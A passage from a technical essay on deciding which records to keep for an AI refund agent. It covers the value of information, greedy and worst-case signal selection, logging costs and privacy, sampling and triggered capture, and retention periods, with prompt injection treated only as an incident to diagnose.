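The theorem has exceptions. If the decision maker starts out undecided between two actions, even a slight hint can be valuable, as it was when the shop's two causes were equally likely. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) argues that the result also depends on the form the information takes. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example in bits. If the decision maker gets the most useful information possible for each amount, its marginal value starts out positive and never rises. If they get the least useful, a small amount is almost always worthless.

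A signal that fires in only 3% of injections but never after a misread instruction removes about 0.016 bits of uncertainty, as does the shop's weak signal. The weak signal is worth $0, but the rare one is worth $2,400 per incident because it is conclusive when it fires. If the shop can collect only a little information, it should prefer records that are sometimes conclusive over ones that only ever provide slight evidence.

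### Grouping signals and searching every set

The easiest remedy is to treat complementary signals as one item. Suppose the two weak signals cost $300 a year each. At one incident every five years, the pair is worth $900 a year. Greedy selection would then evaluate one item that costs $600 a year and returns $1.50 per dollar, instead of two items that each return nothing.

Groups of signals can overlap. A run identifier might join the agent's log to the payment log and also to the log of a second agent that checks for fraud, but the shop has to add it only once. The identifier is so easy to add that the shop hardly needs to calculate its value. It is simpler to include it from the start and calculate every other signal's marginal value with it in place.

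Grouping works only if someone knows which signals belong together. An engineer can easily predict that two logs will need a shared identifier, but may not think of the outage list. The shop could test every pair, or 190 pairs for 20 signals. Pairwise testing would find the two coins but not a group of three signals in which every pair is worthless.

Searching every set avoids the problem. For 20 signals there are 1,048,576 sets, counting the empty one. If each signal gives a yes-or-no result, a computer can quickly work through the roughly 3.5 billion combinations of results needed to value every set. Getting the probabilities is harder. The 20 signals can produce over a million combinations of results, and the shop can't estimate how common each one is from a few hundred staged failures. If it assumes that the signals are independent given the cause, it needs only one rate per signal for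 each cause, but that assumption rules out complements like the coins.

Testing each set with human investigators would take about 6,000 years of continuous work at the earlier rate of 50 hours per log. If each estimate has a margin of error of thousands of dollars, the set that looks best out of a million probably leads partly by chance, so the shop should test it on new failures.

Chen and Waggoner prove that when signals are complements, a method that can only ask what particular sets of signals are worth can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best value without asking an exponential number of questions. For example, suppose that 10 of the 20 signals are valuable only as a complete group, and the shop can log only 10. There are 184,756 possible groups of that size, and each wrong guess rules out only that group.

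Another option is to replace the dollar value with a similar measure that does have diminishing returns. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) uses such measures to choose tests in interactive troubleshooting. The shop could simply score signals by how many bits of uncertainty about the cause they remove. Both weak signals would then score above zero, so greedy selection could pick them. But this measure ignores the losses from a wrong repair, and it doesn't help with the coins. Troubleshooters can also choose each test after seeing the result of the last one, which the shop can't do.

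### A weaker guarantee

If returns nearly diminish, greedy selection still comes with a guarantee. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how nearly with the submodularity ratio. For a log *L* and a group of signals *S* that it lacks, they calculate:

(sum of what each signal in *S* would add to *L* separately) / (what all of *S* would add to *L* together)

The ratio, written γ, is the lowest result over the relevant logs and groups. It is at least 1 if returns always diminish. If it is below 1, the proof of the 63% guarantee still works, except that each greedy choice closes at least γ/*k* of the remaining gap instead of 1/*k*, where *k* is the maximum number of signals the shop can log. Greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best value. That is 63% for a ratio of 1, 39% for 0.5 and about 10% for 0.1.

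Das and Kempe proved this for choosing variables in linear regression, where the value is how well the chosen variables predict another one. They wanted to explain why greedy methods do well in practice even when variables are highly correlated, and in their experiments the ratio predicted performance better than earlier measures did. *Sensor placement minimizing the state estimation mean square error* (Kohara, Okano and colleagues, 2020) uses a later extension that covers any nonnegative value that never falls when signals are added. The value of a log to a careful reader meets those conditions.

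For the detector and the outage list, the ratio is ($48,000 + $0) / $56,000, or about 0.86, which gives a guarantee of 58%. For the two weak signals, both the ratio and the guarantee are zero. The ratio is therefore helpful for mild complements but not where greedy selection is most likely to fail. It is also hard to calculate, because it requires comparing very many sets. Kohara and colleagues avoid this by deriving a lower limit from the equations of their physical system, but an agent's log has no such equations.

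### Choosing for the worst case

All these methods add up value across causes, so they can favor a log that leaves one type of incident unexplained. A team that doesn't trust its estimates of how common each type is might instead judge each log by the type of incident it helps explain least, and choose the log that scores highest. This resembles minimax regret, but it compares types of incident instead of incident rates.

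Plain greedy selection can fail badly at this, even if the value for each type has diminishing returns. Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, give an example with four observations, which could look like this for the shop:

| Signal | Share of injections explained | Share of settings faults explained |
|---|---|---|
| Page copies | 100% | 0% |
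| Version and settings | 0% | 100% |
| Response times | 1% | 1% |
| Token counts | 1% | 1% |

Suppose the shop can log only two signals. Page copies alone explain 0% of the worst type of incident, as do the version and settings alone, while response times explain 1%. Greedy selection therefore picks response times and then token counts, which together explain 2% of the worst type. Page copies combined with the version and settings would have explained everything. These two signals are complements for the worst case, even though they are unrelated within any single incident.

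Krause and colleagues also prove that no fast method can guarantee any positive fraction of the best worst-case result within the same budget, unless P = NP. Their algorithm, SATURATE, gets around this by allowing a larger budget:

1. It picks a target level halfway between the lowest and highest levels still possible.
2. It caps each type's value at the target, so that doing better than the target on one type earns no extra credit, and averages the capped values. This average has diminishing returns, and it reaches the target only when every type does.
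3. It adds signals greedily until the average reaches the target.
4. If this takes more than the allowed budget, it lowers the target. Otherwise, it saves the set and tries a higher one.

If the target in the example is 50%, page copies raise the capped average to 25%, compared with 1% for response times. The algorithm therefore picks page copies first, then adds the version and settings, and reaches the target with two signals.

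With a large enough increase in budget, SATURATE is guaranteed to do at least as well on the worst type of incident as the best set of signals within the original budget. When each signal either reveals a type of incident or doesn't, the budget must grow by a factor of 1 + ln(*m*), where *m* is the largest number of types that any one signal reveals. In the shop's earlier table of five signals, *m* is 2, so the $10,000 budget would have to grow to about $16,900. All five signals together cost $17,000, so the guarantee is practically useless there.

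The algorithm does much better in practice than it is guaranteed to. Krause and colleagues ran it without any extra budget to choose among 167 locations for measuring rainfall in the Pacific Northwest, with the goal of reducing uncertainty at the least certain location. It did far better than plain greedy selection. It came close to a standard search method with seven settings to tune, and did better than that method for 30 or more sensors. Its average uncertainty was also comparable to that of a greedy method designed to minimize the average. The longer journal version, *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008), shows how to balance the average against the worst case.

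The same approach can prepare for the loss of a record. In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues use SATURATE to place monitors in a computer network when some may fail by accident or through tampering. For the shop, each "type" would be the loss of a different signal. The log that greedy selection chose earlier (tool records, version and settings, and permissions) is worth $28,000 a year, but only $10,000 if the tool records are lost. If the shop replaced permissions with page copies, the log would be worth $24,000 normally and at least $16,000 after the loss of any one signal. The page copies added nothing before, but here they serve as a backup. No log within the $10,000 budget has a higher worst-case value.

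This protection is expensive because the second log also costs $2,000 more a year. If the tool records are the only signal at risk, the second log is the better choice on average only when the chance of losing them is above 60%. A shop with records that unreliable should probably fix the logging software first.

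## What agent records cost

The comparisons so far assume that each of the refund agent's five signals costs between $1,000 and $5,000 a year. These costs affect the choice of log as much as the values do, so the shop should check where they come from.

Cloud logging services charge for taking records in, which they call ingestion, and for storing them. They may also charge for sending records elsewhere, for indexing them so that people can find them, and for each search. The bill doesn't include the engineering work needed to capture a signal, the time people spend reading it, any slowdown of the agent, or the risk that the log exposes private data or passwords. The service's charges are easier to estimate than these because they depend mostly on volume.

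### How much data a run leaves behind

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured this volume with a benchmark called AgentFootprint. They ran eight frameworks for building agents a total of 1,061 times and measured how much data each run left on disk. In the main experiment, an agent answered five questions about ten documents of roughly 60 KB each and had to reread some of them. The frameworks all used the same model, tools and tasks, but each used the storage setup described in its own documentation.

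Six of the frameworks stored enough to reconstruct the exact conversation behind each call to the model. To check this, Yu and colleagues intercepted 194 calls and rebuilt the conversation behind every one from the stored files. The six stores ranged from 0.33 MB per task for the OpenAI Agents SDK to 5.10 MB for LangGraph. Only two of the six also stored the agent's standing instructions, so an operator might have to log those separately, however large the store is.

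LangGraph's store is larger mainly because it saves a snapshot of the whole conversation at every step. Suppose each of *n* steps adds *m* bytes of text:

Saving each new piece once: *m* × *n*

Saving the whole conversation every time: *m* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

For an agent that reads a 2 KB file 200 times, the first formula gives 0.4 MB and the second about 40 MB. When Yu and colleagues ran this test, LangGraph stored 323 MB, presumably because the conversation also contained the model's own messages and each read produced more than one snapshot.

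For three of the frameworks in this test, volume grew faster than linearly with run length. Doubling the length of a run multiplied their volume by about 3.3 to 3.9 on average. LangGraph's volume only about doubled between 100 and 200 readings, so these rates may not hold for longer runs.

The refund agent's runs are short, but it could have the same problem if all its requests shared one session. Yu and colleagues ran ten identical tasks in LangGraph. The tasks left 5.8 MB of data in total when each had its own session, but 95.2 MB when they shared one, because each new task saved the accumulated history again. The shop can avoid this by starting a new session for every request.

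Volumes also vary within a single business. Yu and colleagues measured an agent that a company uses to prepare supply-chain quotes. The median across eight tasks was 715 KB of records, but one task produced 131 MB, compared with 2.6 MB of finished documents. An operator who estimated yearly volume from a few typical runs could easily miss most of it.

Yu and colleagues examined 108 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, and found no detectable correlation between the volume of exported records and the share of bugs fixed. The teams chose what to export, and the volume ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per bug. The study did not test whether the extra records would have helped anyone explain a failure, so it doesn't show that they were worthless.

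### Storing each block once

Most of the difference between frameworks comes from repetition. When Yu and colleagues changed LangGraph to keep only its newest snapshot, the store shrank from 5.10 to 0.31 MB per task, and they could still reconstruct the conversation exactly. However, the older snapshots may have other uses, such as restarting a run from an earlier point.

Software can also remove repetition without deleting any information. The method, called content addressing, has three steps:

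1. The software calculates a hash of each large block of text. A hash is a short code that is, for practical purposes, unique to that text.
2. It stores the block once, under its hash.
3. Wherever the same block appears again, it stores only the hash.

Yu and colleagues applied this to blocks larger than 1 KB and compressed them. Stored volume fell by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, depending on the framework, and all 310 files passed the tests for restoring their contents. Compressing the entire store as one archive saved even more, reducing LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, but reading any of it requires unpacking the whole archive. A single archive would therefore suit old logs that people rarely open.

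Content addressing removes only exact duplicates. A policy page that never changes would need one stored copy for all 100,000 refund requests, but if the page displayed the current time, every copy would be stored as new.

### The refund agent's bill

If the refund agent left as much data per request as the agents in the main experiment, its 100,000 requests would produce 33 to 510 GB a year. The true volume is probably lower, because a refund request should require reading much less than 600 KB of documents.

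The table's prices for both volumes are based on the US East examples in *Amazon CloudWatch*, a price list from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The search price comes from AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*. The calculation assumes that the shop keeps each record for a year, that stored records compress to a fifth of their size, as in AWS's example, and that each request has eight steps to index.

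| Item | Price | 33 GB a year | 510 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | $0.50 per GB | $16.50 | $255.00 |
| Storage | $0.03 per compressed GB per month | $2.38 | $36.72 |
| Transfer to another company's service | $0.09 per GB | $2.97 | $45.90 |
| Indexing | $0.75 per million steps | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 20 searches of the whole year's log | $0.005 per GB searched | $3.30 | $51.00 |
| Finding and masking sensitive data | $0.12 per GB | $3.96 | $61.20 |
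| Total | | $29.71 | $450.42 |

The totals are somewhat high because they ignore free allowances and include items the shop might not need. Even so, the larger total is less than 3% of the $17,000 that the shop's five signals supposedly cost together.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging* lists a one-time charge of $0.50 per GiB (about 1.07 GB), which includes indexing, searches and the first 30 days of storage, and then $0.01 per GiB for each further month. Ingestion and a year's storage would cost the shop about $19 for the smaller volume and $290 for the larger, almost the same as the $19 and $292 at AWS. Google also gives each project 50 GiB of free ingestion every month. If the shop logged nothing else there, it would pay only for storage, at most $52 a year.

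At AWS's prices, ingesting a record costs about seven times as much as storing it for a year, so deleting records sooner would hardly reduce this bill. Microsoft says ingestion is the largest part of the bill for most customers of Azure Monitor, its competing service, though that bill doesn't include what they spend on staff.

Logging costs matter more for agents with long runs. Ingesting logs and storing them for a year costs about $0.57 per GB, so the bill would reach $4,000 a year at about 7,000 GB, or 70 MB per task for 100,000 tasks. If every task left 131 MB, as the largest quoting task did, the bill would be about $7,500 a year. Very large operators can pay less per GB. For example, AWS (2025) introduced volume discounts that cut the price of logs from Lambda, its service for running code on demand, from $0.50 per GB to as little as $0.05.

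Removing repetition is therefore worth little to the shop. Content addressing would reduce LangGraph's 510 GB to about 50 GB and save around $250 a year, which might not pay for the work of setting it up. The same method would save an operator with 10,000 tasks a day around $9,000 a year.

### Capture, slowdown and reading time

Developers worry about much more than the cost of storing logs. *A Qualitative Study of the Benefits and Costs of Logging* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2020) draws on answers from 66 open-source developers about the costs of logging and an analysis of 223 reports of logging problems from three large projects.

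| Cost | Developers who mentioned it (of 66) | Problem reports that raised it (of 223) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower software | 44 | 10 |
| Noise that hides important information | 40 | 38 |
| Storage | 27 | 11 |
| Writing and maintaining the logging code | 13 | 30 |
| Collecting, processing and managing logs | 10 | 16 |
| Confusing users | 8 | 88 |
| Exposing sensitive data | 2 | 9 |

Slowdown was the most common answer in the survey but came up in less than 5% of the problem reports. Some developers didn't consider it a problem. The slowdown can be serious if a program runs the same logging statement thousands of times. In one report, disabling such a statement made a process 20% faster. Even a disabled statement can slow down a program that assembles the text before checking whether to record it.

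Slowing an agent down probably costs little. AgentSight, which monitors agents from outside, slowed three programming workloads by an average of 2.9%. If the refund agent cost 10 cents per request to run (this and the other figures for the shop are illustrative), a 2.9% increase would add $290 a year. The real increase should be smaller, since model providers usually charge by the token rather than by the minute.

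Large costs are more likely to come from engineering work. At $100 an hour, $1,000 a year pays for only ten hours. A record of permissions takes up almost no space, but the code that attaches it to each payment needs repair whenever the shop's access system changes. Twenty hours of repairs a year would account for the $2,000 the shop expects to pay for this signal.

Reading time depends on how the shop uses the log. If an investigation takes 50 hours and the shop has one incident every five years, investigations cost an average of $1,000 a year. Routine checks can cost more. Reviewing one request in 1,000, at half an hour each, would take 50 hours a year and cost $5,000.

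For each signal, the shop should count only the review time it adds, because reviewers would spend most of that time whatever the log contained. If reading the agent's written reasoning took an extra five minutes for each of the 100 reviewed requests, it would add about $830 a year. A signal can also save time, for example if a run identifier lets a reviewer find the matching payment at once.

The developers Li and colleagues surveyed seldom calculated any of this. They balanced costs and benefits ad hoc, for example by adding records after a problem or adjusting how much they logged by trial and error. This can work for recurring faults but works badly for rare incidents.

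### Private data and passwords

Only 2 of the 66 developers mentioned exposure of sensitive data. None listed removing such data as a way to balance costs and benefits, although it came up in eight of the problem reports. The question was open-ended and only 5% of the developers contacted replied, so the low count shows what came to mind for those who replied, not what they would consider important if asked. Still, people who choose what to log could easily leave this cost out.

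Sensitive data often gets into a log by accident. The problem reports that Li and colleagues studied include passwords in plain text, web addresses containing a username and password, and keys to cloud storage. In one case, the software logged any setting it didn't recognize, so if a user had misspelled the name of a password setting, the software would have logged the password. Agents can log sensitive data in more ways, because they copy text freely between tools, messages and written reasoning. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for companies that build agents, lists personal data and credentials in reasoning records as a common mistake.

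The shop can treat exposure like any other uncertain loss:

Expected privacy loss per year = chance of a leak in a year × customers affected × loss per customer

Suppose the log of tool inputs and outputs contains the details of 100,000 customers and has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, and that a leak would cost $8 per customer. The expected loss is 0.005 × 100,000 × $8 = $4,000 a year, or nine times the larger cloud bill.

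None of these three inputs is easy to estimate, but the shop can again find the point where its decision would change. The tool records are worth $18,000 a year on their own. If their other costs are $1,000, they are worth keeping as long as the expected privacy loss is below $17,000, which means a yearly chance of a leak below about 2.1%.

The loss should include harm to customers as well as what the shop would pay. A shop that counted only its own losses would store too much, because customers bear part of the risk and have no say in what it logs. But the shop should count only the risk that the log adds. The order database already contains most of the same details, so the added risk is mainly that someone could steal them from a second place. Laws on personal data can also rule out a record that passes this test.

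Passwords and access keys need a separate estimate, because leaking one working key can do more damage than leaking thousands of customer records. If a thief could take $500,000 with a key to the payment system, a 0.5% annual chance of exposure would add $2,500 a year to the log's expected cost. An investigator hardly ever needs the key itself, so the shop should keep keys out of the log and replace them often in case one gets in.

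### Redaction and hashes

Redaction means removing or masking sensitive details. AWS recommends doing this before the record is stored, because otherwise anyone who can open the log could see them. But details redacted before storage are lost as permanently as if they had never been recorded, so redaction can reduce the log's usefulness as well as the risk of exposure.

Suppose redaction removes 90% of the expected privacy loss from the tool records, saving $3,600 a year, and costs at most $61 a year in scanning charges. But it might also hide some of the wrong order numbers and amounts that the shop keeps the records to find. Finding those errors is worth $8,000 a year, so redaction pays for itself if it hides fewer than about 44% of them. The shop can measure that share by redacting the traces of its staged failures.

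Hashing loses less information than masking. If the shop stored a hash of each account number, an engineer could still check whether a refund went to the account that paid for the order, because equal numbers have equal hashes. But the engineer couldn't see whether a wrong number was off by one digit, which would suggest a copying mistake, or belonged to an unrelated account, which would point toward fraud.

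A plain hash also gives weak protection to short numbers. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief could hash all of them and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The shop has to use the same key for every record it wants to compare.

The usefulness of a web page's hash depends on who keeps the original page. If the shop saves every version of its own refund policy, a hash is enough to show which version the agent read. A hash of an outside parcel-tracking page can confirm that a copy obtained elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recreate the page from it.

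Content addressing creates privacy problems. Yu and colleagues point out that identical hashes can reveal that two customers' records contain the same text, and that someone with access to a shared store may be able to test whether it contains a particular item. Deletion is also harder, because removing a customer's trace and its references leaves the text in storage until the shop finds and deletes the blocks that no other trace uses. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate store for each client organization, which gives up some of the savings.

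### Which assumed costs hold up

The shop can now compare these estimates with the assumptions behind the table. It assumed that written reasoning repeats the customer details in the tool records, that each page is 60 KB, and that page copies contain customer details only for the 5% of requests that involve a parcel-tracking page.

| Signal | Assumed yearly cost | Cloud charges | Expected privacy loss | Left for engineering and reading time |
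|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | $5,000 | At most $450 | $4,000 | At least $550 (5.5 hours) |
| Written reasoning | $5,000 | At most $450 | $4,000 | At least $550 (5.5 hours) |
| Copies of retrieved pages | $4,000 | Under $10 | $200 | About $3,800 (38 hours) |
| Software version and settings | $1,000 | About $1 | $0 | About $1,000 (10 hours) |
| Permissions | $2,000 | About $1 | $0 | About $2,000 (20 hours) |

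Four of the five figures are plausible. The tool records and the reasoning are a burden to keep mainly because of what they could expose, and the version, settings and permissions mainly because of the work they require.

The costs of the tool records and the reasoning also overlap. If a leak of the tool records would already expose a customer's details, repeating them in the reasoning adds little harm. With a complete overlap, adding the reasoning to a log that already has the tool records would cost $1,000 instead of $5,000. Adding it to the log that greedy selection chose would bring the total to $9,000, still within the $10,000 budget. If the reasoning revealed "other causes" worth $6,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the shop would gain that value for $1,000. Greedy selection treats the cost of each signal as fixed, so the shop should recalculate costs as well as values after each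 choice.

The $4,000 for page copies is the hardest figure to justify. Storage accounts for almost none of it, and 38 hours of work a year seems a lot for saving text that already passes through the agent's software. If the copies cost $1,000 a year, storing them alone would be worthwhile with one incident every 48 years instead of one every 12. The shop could also add them to the tool records, version and settings, and permissions for a total of $9,000. If the shop lost the tool records, the copies would raise the value of the remaining log from $10,000 to $20,000 a year.

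## Sampling, triggered capture and retention periods

After choosing its signals, the shop can use less storage and reduce privacy risk by recording one run in ten, saving full details only when something looks wrong, or deleting everything after a month. With any of these, it may lose a trace that an investigator needs.

### Random samples

Uniform sampling keeps each run with the same probability *q*, so a log has only a chance *q* of containing an incident that happens once. Suppose a record of every run is worth *V* a year, has costs *C* that depend on volume, and needs a fixed amount of engineering work *F*. With sampling, the shop's yearly gain is:

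*q* × *V* − *q* × *C* − *F* = *q* × (*V* − *C*) − *F*

For one-off incidents, an intermediate sampling rate is never the best choice, because the value and the variable cost fall in the same proportion as the shop records fewer runs. If *V* is larger than *C*, recording fewer runs always reduces the gain. If *V* is smaller, the shop should record none.

Sampling saves little when most of the cost is fixed. If the shop has one incident every five years, the page copies are worth $9,600 a year (this and the shop's other figures are illustrative). They cost an assumed $4,000, but about $3,800 of that is for work the shop has to do at any sampling rate. Copying pages for only 10% of runs would therefore save less than $200 and lose $8,640 of value.

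Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If a fault occurs *k* times, the chance of capturing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Sampling rate | Chance of capturing a one-off incident | Chance of capturing a fault that occurs 50 times | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

The last column is always about 3/*q*, by the rule of three. Sampling also delays the first useful trace. At a 10% sampling rate, the first occurrence logged is on average the tenth, so a fault that occurs 50 times a year would take about ten weeks to leave a trace instead of one week.

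Sampling has to keep or drop each run as a whole. If the software sampled each of a run's eight steps separately at 10%, only one run in 100 million would have a complete trace. Tracing software therefore usually makes the decision once per run and passes it along with the run's identifier. It can also calculate the decision from a hash of the identifier, so that the refund agent and the fraud-checking agent always keep the same runs.

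The shop can do better by sampling unevenly. About 5% of its requests involve an outside parcel-tracking page. If hidden instructions can arrive only through those pages, the shop can copy pages for just these requests without losing any of the copies' value for detecting injections.

### Deciding at the start, at the end or on a trigger

A random sample is usually chosen at the start of a run, before anyone can know how the run will turn out. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, describe two alternatives for software that spreads each request over many machines. The machines can send all their records to a central collector, which decides what to keep once the request has finished. Or each machine can hold its records briefly and send them only if something goes wrong. Their system for doing this, Hindsight, works as follows:

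1. Every machine writes full records of every request into a fixed block of its own memory, 1 GB by default.
2. As a request moves between machines, it leaves each one the address of the machine it came from.
3. When the software detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the request's identifier.
4. A coordinator follows the addresses from machine to machine, and each machine sends its part of the trace to permanent storage.
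5. When its memory fills up, a machine overwrites the requests it has gone longest without seeing.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested all three approaches on a simulated system of 93 services, modeled on records from Alibaba. They marked 1% of requests as unusual when they finished, then counted how many of these had complete traces.

| When the system decides | Unusual requests captured | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network traffic |
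|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, keeping 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB per second |
| At the end | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB per second |
| On a trigger | 99% to 100% at every load | Less than 3.5% | 2.6 MB per second |

Deciding at the end whether to keep a trace failed under load because the collector couldn't keep up and machines dropped parts of traces. Making the services wait until their records had been sent saved more traces, but cut peak throughput by 42%.

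The results show that Hindsight reliably saves the requests a trigger points to. The test didn't measure how often a trigger would recognize a real incident, because the software fired a trigger for every marked request. Many operators have settled for sampling at the start of each request. Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that some large systems keep as few as 0.001% of requests. At that rate, the shop would store about one refund request a year.

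A trigger can also save related runs. In one test, the researchers sent ten resource-heavy requests that clogged a queue in HDFS, the file storage system. The trigger fired when a later, harmless request had waited too long. Hindsight captured all ten resource-heavy requests because the trigger also saved the ten requests before the delayed one, and fired again as the delays continued. Similarly, after a suspicious refund, the shop could save every recent run that had read the same page.

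Hindsight's main limitation is that its default memory holds only about a minute of records, so a customer's report of a missing refund two weeks later would come far too late to trigger capture. In a test with only 100 MB of memory, it captured over 90% of traces when the trigger came up to 3 seconds late, but less than 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late.

The shop can wait much longer because it handles only about one request every five minutes. At the earlier estimate of 33 to 510 GB a year, 30 days of full records would take up 3 to 42 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The shop could hold everything for weeks and treat a complaint, a disputed payment or a fraud review as the trigger.

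Suppose the shop's triggers fire for 60% of incidents and 1% of ordinary runs. Permanently saving the runs that fire a trigger would keep 60% of the records' value while storing about 1% of the records. A random 1% sample would keep only 1% of the value. A small random sample is still worth adding because it can reveal recurring faults that nobody wrote a trigger for.

### Logs that change during operation

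Some systems adjust what they log while they are running. Log2, which Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2015) developed at Microsoft, keeps records of slow operations within a fixed budget. It gives each record a score:

Score = (*t* − μ − τ) / σ

Here *t* is how long the operation took, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of its past times, and τ is a tolerance for harmless delays. Log2 immediately discards records that score below a threshold. Every 30 seconds it ranks the rest, writes the highest-scoring ones to disk until it reaches the budget, and adjusts the threshold to match the recent volume.

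In a two-hour test on blogging software, Log2 wrote an average of 104 entries every 30 seconds instead of 3,800, a cut of over 97%. It still captured almost all of the problems the researchers had planted. Two sampling methods with a similar volume captured 2% and 6% of them.

Ding and colleagues also tested Log2 on records from a large Microsoft service, where it found 98% of the slowest operations while keeping less than 1% of the data. That test was easier than it sounds, because they scored each operation by how long it took, which directly measures slowness. The refund shop could score payments by how far they differ from the usual amount, but fraudulent refunds of ordinary amounts would score low and be left out of the log.

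*VAIF*, by Toslali, Ates and colleagues, describes a system that instead switches on extra logging after a problem appears. It is based on the idea that requests which follow the same steps should take about the same time. If their times vary widely, VAIF finds the part of the process that contributes most to the variation, turns on a log point there, collects new traces and repeats the search. The extra log point might show, for example, that the fast requests found their data in a cache and the slow ones had to read it from disk. In tests on HDFS and on OpenStack, which manages cloud computers, VAIF found the sources of problems by switching on 3% to 37% of the available log points. A later system, described in *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (2024), needed 10% to 28%. It uses a bandit method, which balances trying new log points against using ones that have already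 helped.

Log20 chooses logging statements by entropy and can repeat the calculation as the workload changes. Between updates, a sudden change could make a rarely used statement print thousands of entries. To prevent this, Log20 suggests that each statement record only its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th occurrences, and so on. A fault that happened 50 times would then leave six entries, about as many as 10% sampling, but would always include the first occurrence. Applying this method to an agent requires software that can recognize two runs as the same kind of event.

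Log2 and VAIF differ in whether they can help with a one-off incident. Log2 filters records after the software has produced them, so it can keep the record of a single unusual event. VAIF starts producing detailed records only after it detects a problem, so the problem has to happen again before those records can capture it.

### Choosing the next signal from the last result

The earlier guarantee for greedy selection covers a log that the shop chooses all at once. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend it to choices made one at a time, with each result known before the next choice. Write *D* for everything observed so far, and Δ(*x* | *D*) for the expected gain from adding signal *x* after those observations. The problem is adaptive submodular if further observations never increase this gain:

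Δ(*x* | *D*) ≥ Δ(*x* | *D′*) whenever *D′* contains all the observations in *D*

If the expected gain is also never negative, repeatedly adding the signal with the highest expected gain achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of choices. With rough estimates of the gains, the choices still achieve at least 39% of that value if each has at least half the highest available expected gain.

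Adaptive choice can save a lot of logging. Suppose a recurring fault starts at one of the refund agent's eight steps, all equally likely, and a check between two steps shows whether the run was still correct at that point. A fixed log would need all seven checks to identify the step from a single run. With an adaptive log, the first check could go in the middle and each later one in the middle of the steps that remain, so three checks would be enough to find the step.

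However, the fault has to occur three times. The search takes about three weeks if the fault occurs weekly, but would take 15 years if it occurs once every five years. For rare incidents, adaptive selection is more useful for deciding which stored records to read first.

Golovin and Krause list two cases that the theory doesn't directly cover. In the first, signals are worth more together than separately, given what the observer already knows. In the second, choosing a signal changes the situation, as it would if extra logging slowed the agent enough to hide a timing fault.

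The theory also applies to finding a cause at the lowest average cost, although the original proof for that case contained an error. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) reports that a corrected proof gave a weaker bound, and proves a stronger one of the kind first claimed. The error did not affect the 63% result.

### How long to keep a record

A record is useful only if it still exists when somebody discovers the incident. Suppose the shop takes 20 days on average to discover an incident, and is equally likely to discover a hidden one on any day, however old it is. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that an incident is still undiscovered after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/20). If the shop keeps records for 30 days, it will discover 78% of incidents before their records are deleted. If it keeps them for 90 days, that rises to 99%.

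To choose a period, the shop can compare the benefit and cost of one more day. Let *p* be the chance that a run is an incident, *V* the value of its record to an investigation, *k* the daily cost of keeping the record, and *m* the average delay in days. The chance of discovering an incident in this record on the next day is about *p* × *e*^(−*t*/*m*) / *m*. Keeping the record is worthwhile while this chance times *V* is greater than *k*, or equivalently while:

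*p* × *e*^(−*t*/*m*) × *V* > *k* × *m*

The left side is the chance of a still undiscovered incident times its value. The right side is the cost of keeping the record until the shop would expect to discover the incident. With an exponential delay, that expected wait is always *m* more days. The two sides are equal at:

*t* = *m* × ln(*pV* / (*k* × *m*))

The tool records are worth $18,000 a year on their own, or 18 cents per request. Holding a full year of them has an expected privacy loss of $4,000 and costs up to $37 in storage, which is about a hundredth of a cent per request per day. The rule gives a retention period of 88 days. The table leaves out costs that don't depend on the period, such as engineering:

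| Retention period | Value kept per year | Cost of holding the records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $13,980 | $330 | $13,650 |
| 90 days | $17,800 | $1,000 | $16,800 |
| 180 days | $18,000 | $1,990 | $16,010 |
| 1 year | $18,000 | $4,040 | $13,960 |

The best retention period differs between signals. Page copies have a much lower privacy cost, so under the same rule the shop would keep them for about 136 days. The software version and settings contain no customer data and take up almost no space, so the shop could keep them for years.

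Because of the logarithm, errors in the incident rate or the losses matter less in choosing a retention period than in deciding whether to record a signal at all. If the true value of the tool records were twice as high, the best period would be only 14 days longer. The discovery delay matters much more. If it averaged 60 days, the best period would be 198 days, and a 30-day log would catch only 39% of incidents. The shop can estimate the delay from the time between refund and complaint in ordinary disputes.

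The exponential assumption may underestimate how long some fraud stays hidden. Suppose the shop discovers 90% of incidents after an average of 10 days and the other 10% after an average of 110 days. The overall average is still 20 days, but a 90-day log now covers 96% of incidents instead of 99%. The incidents it misses could be the most expensive, because fraud that stays hidden longer has more time to repeat.

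### What AI developers keep

Model providers also keep records, usually for up to 30 days under their standard terms for business API customers. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or the prevention of harm requires longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for inputs and outputs, with exceptions that include enforcing its usage policy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic could keep data on detected violations for up to two years.

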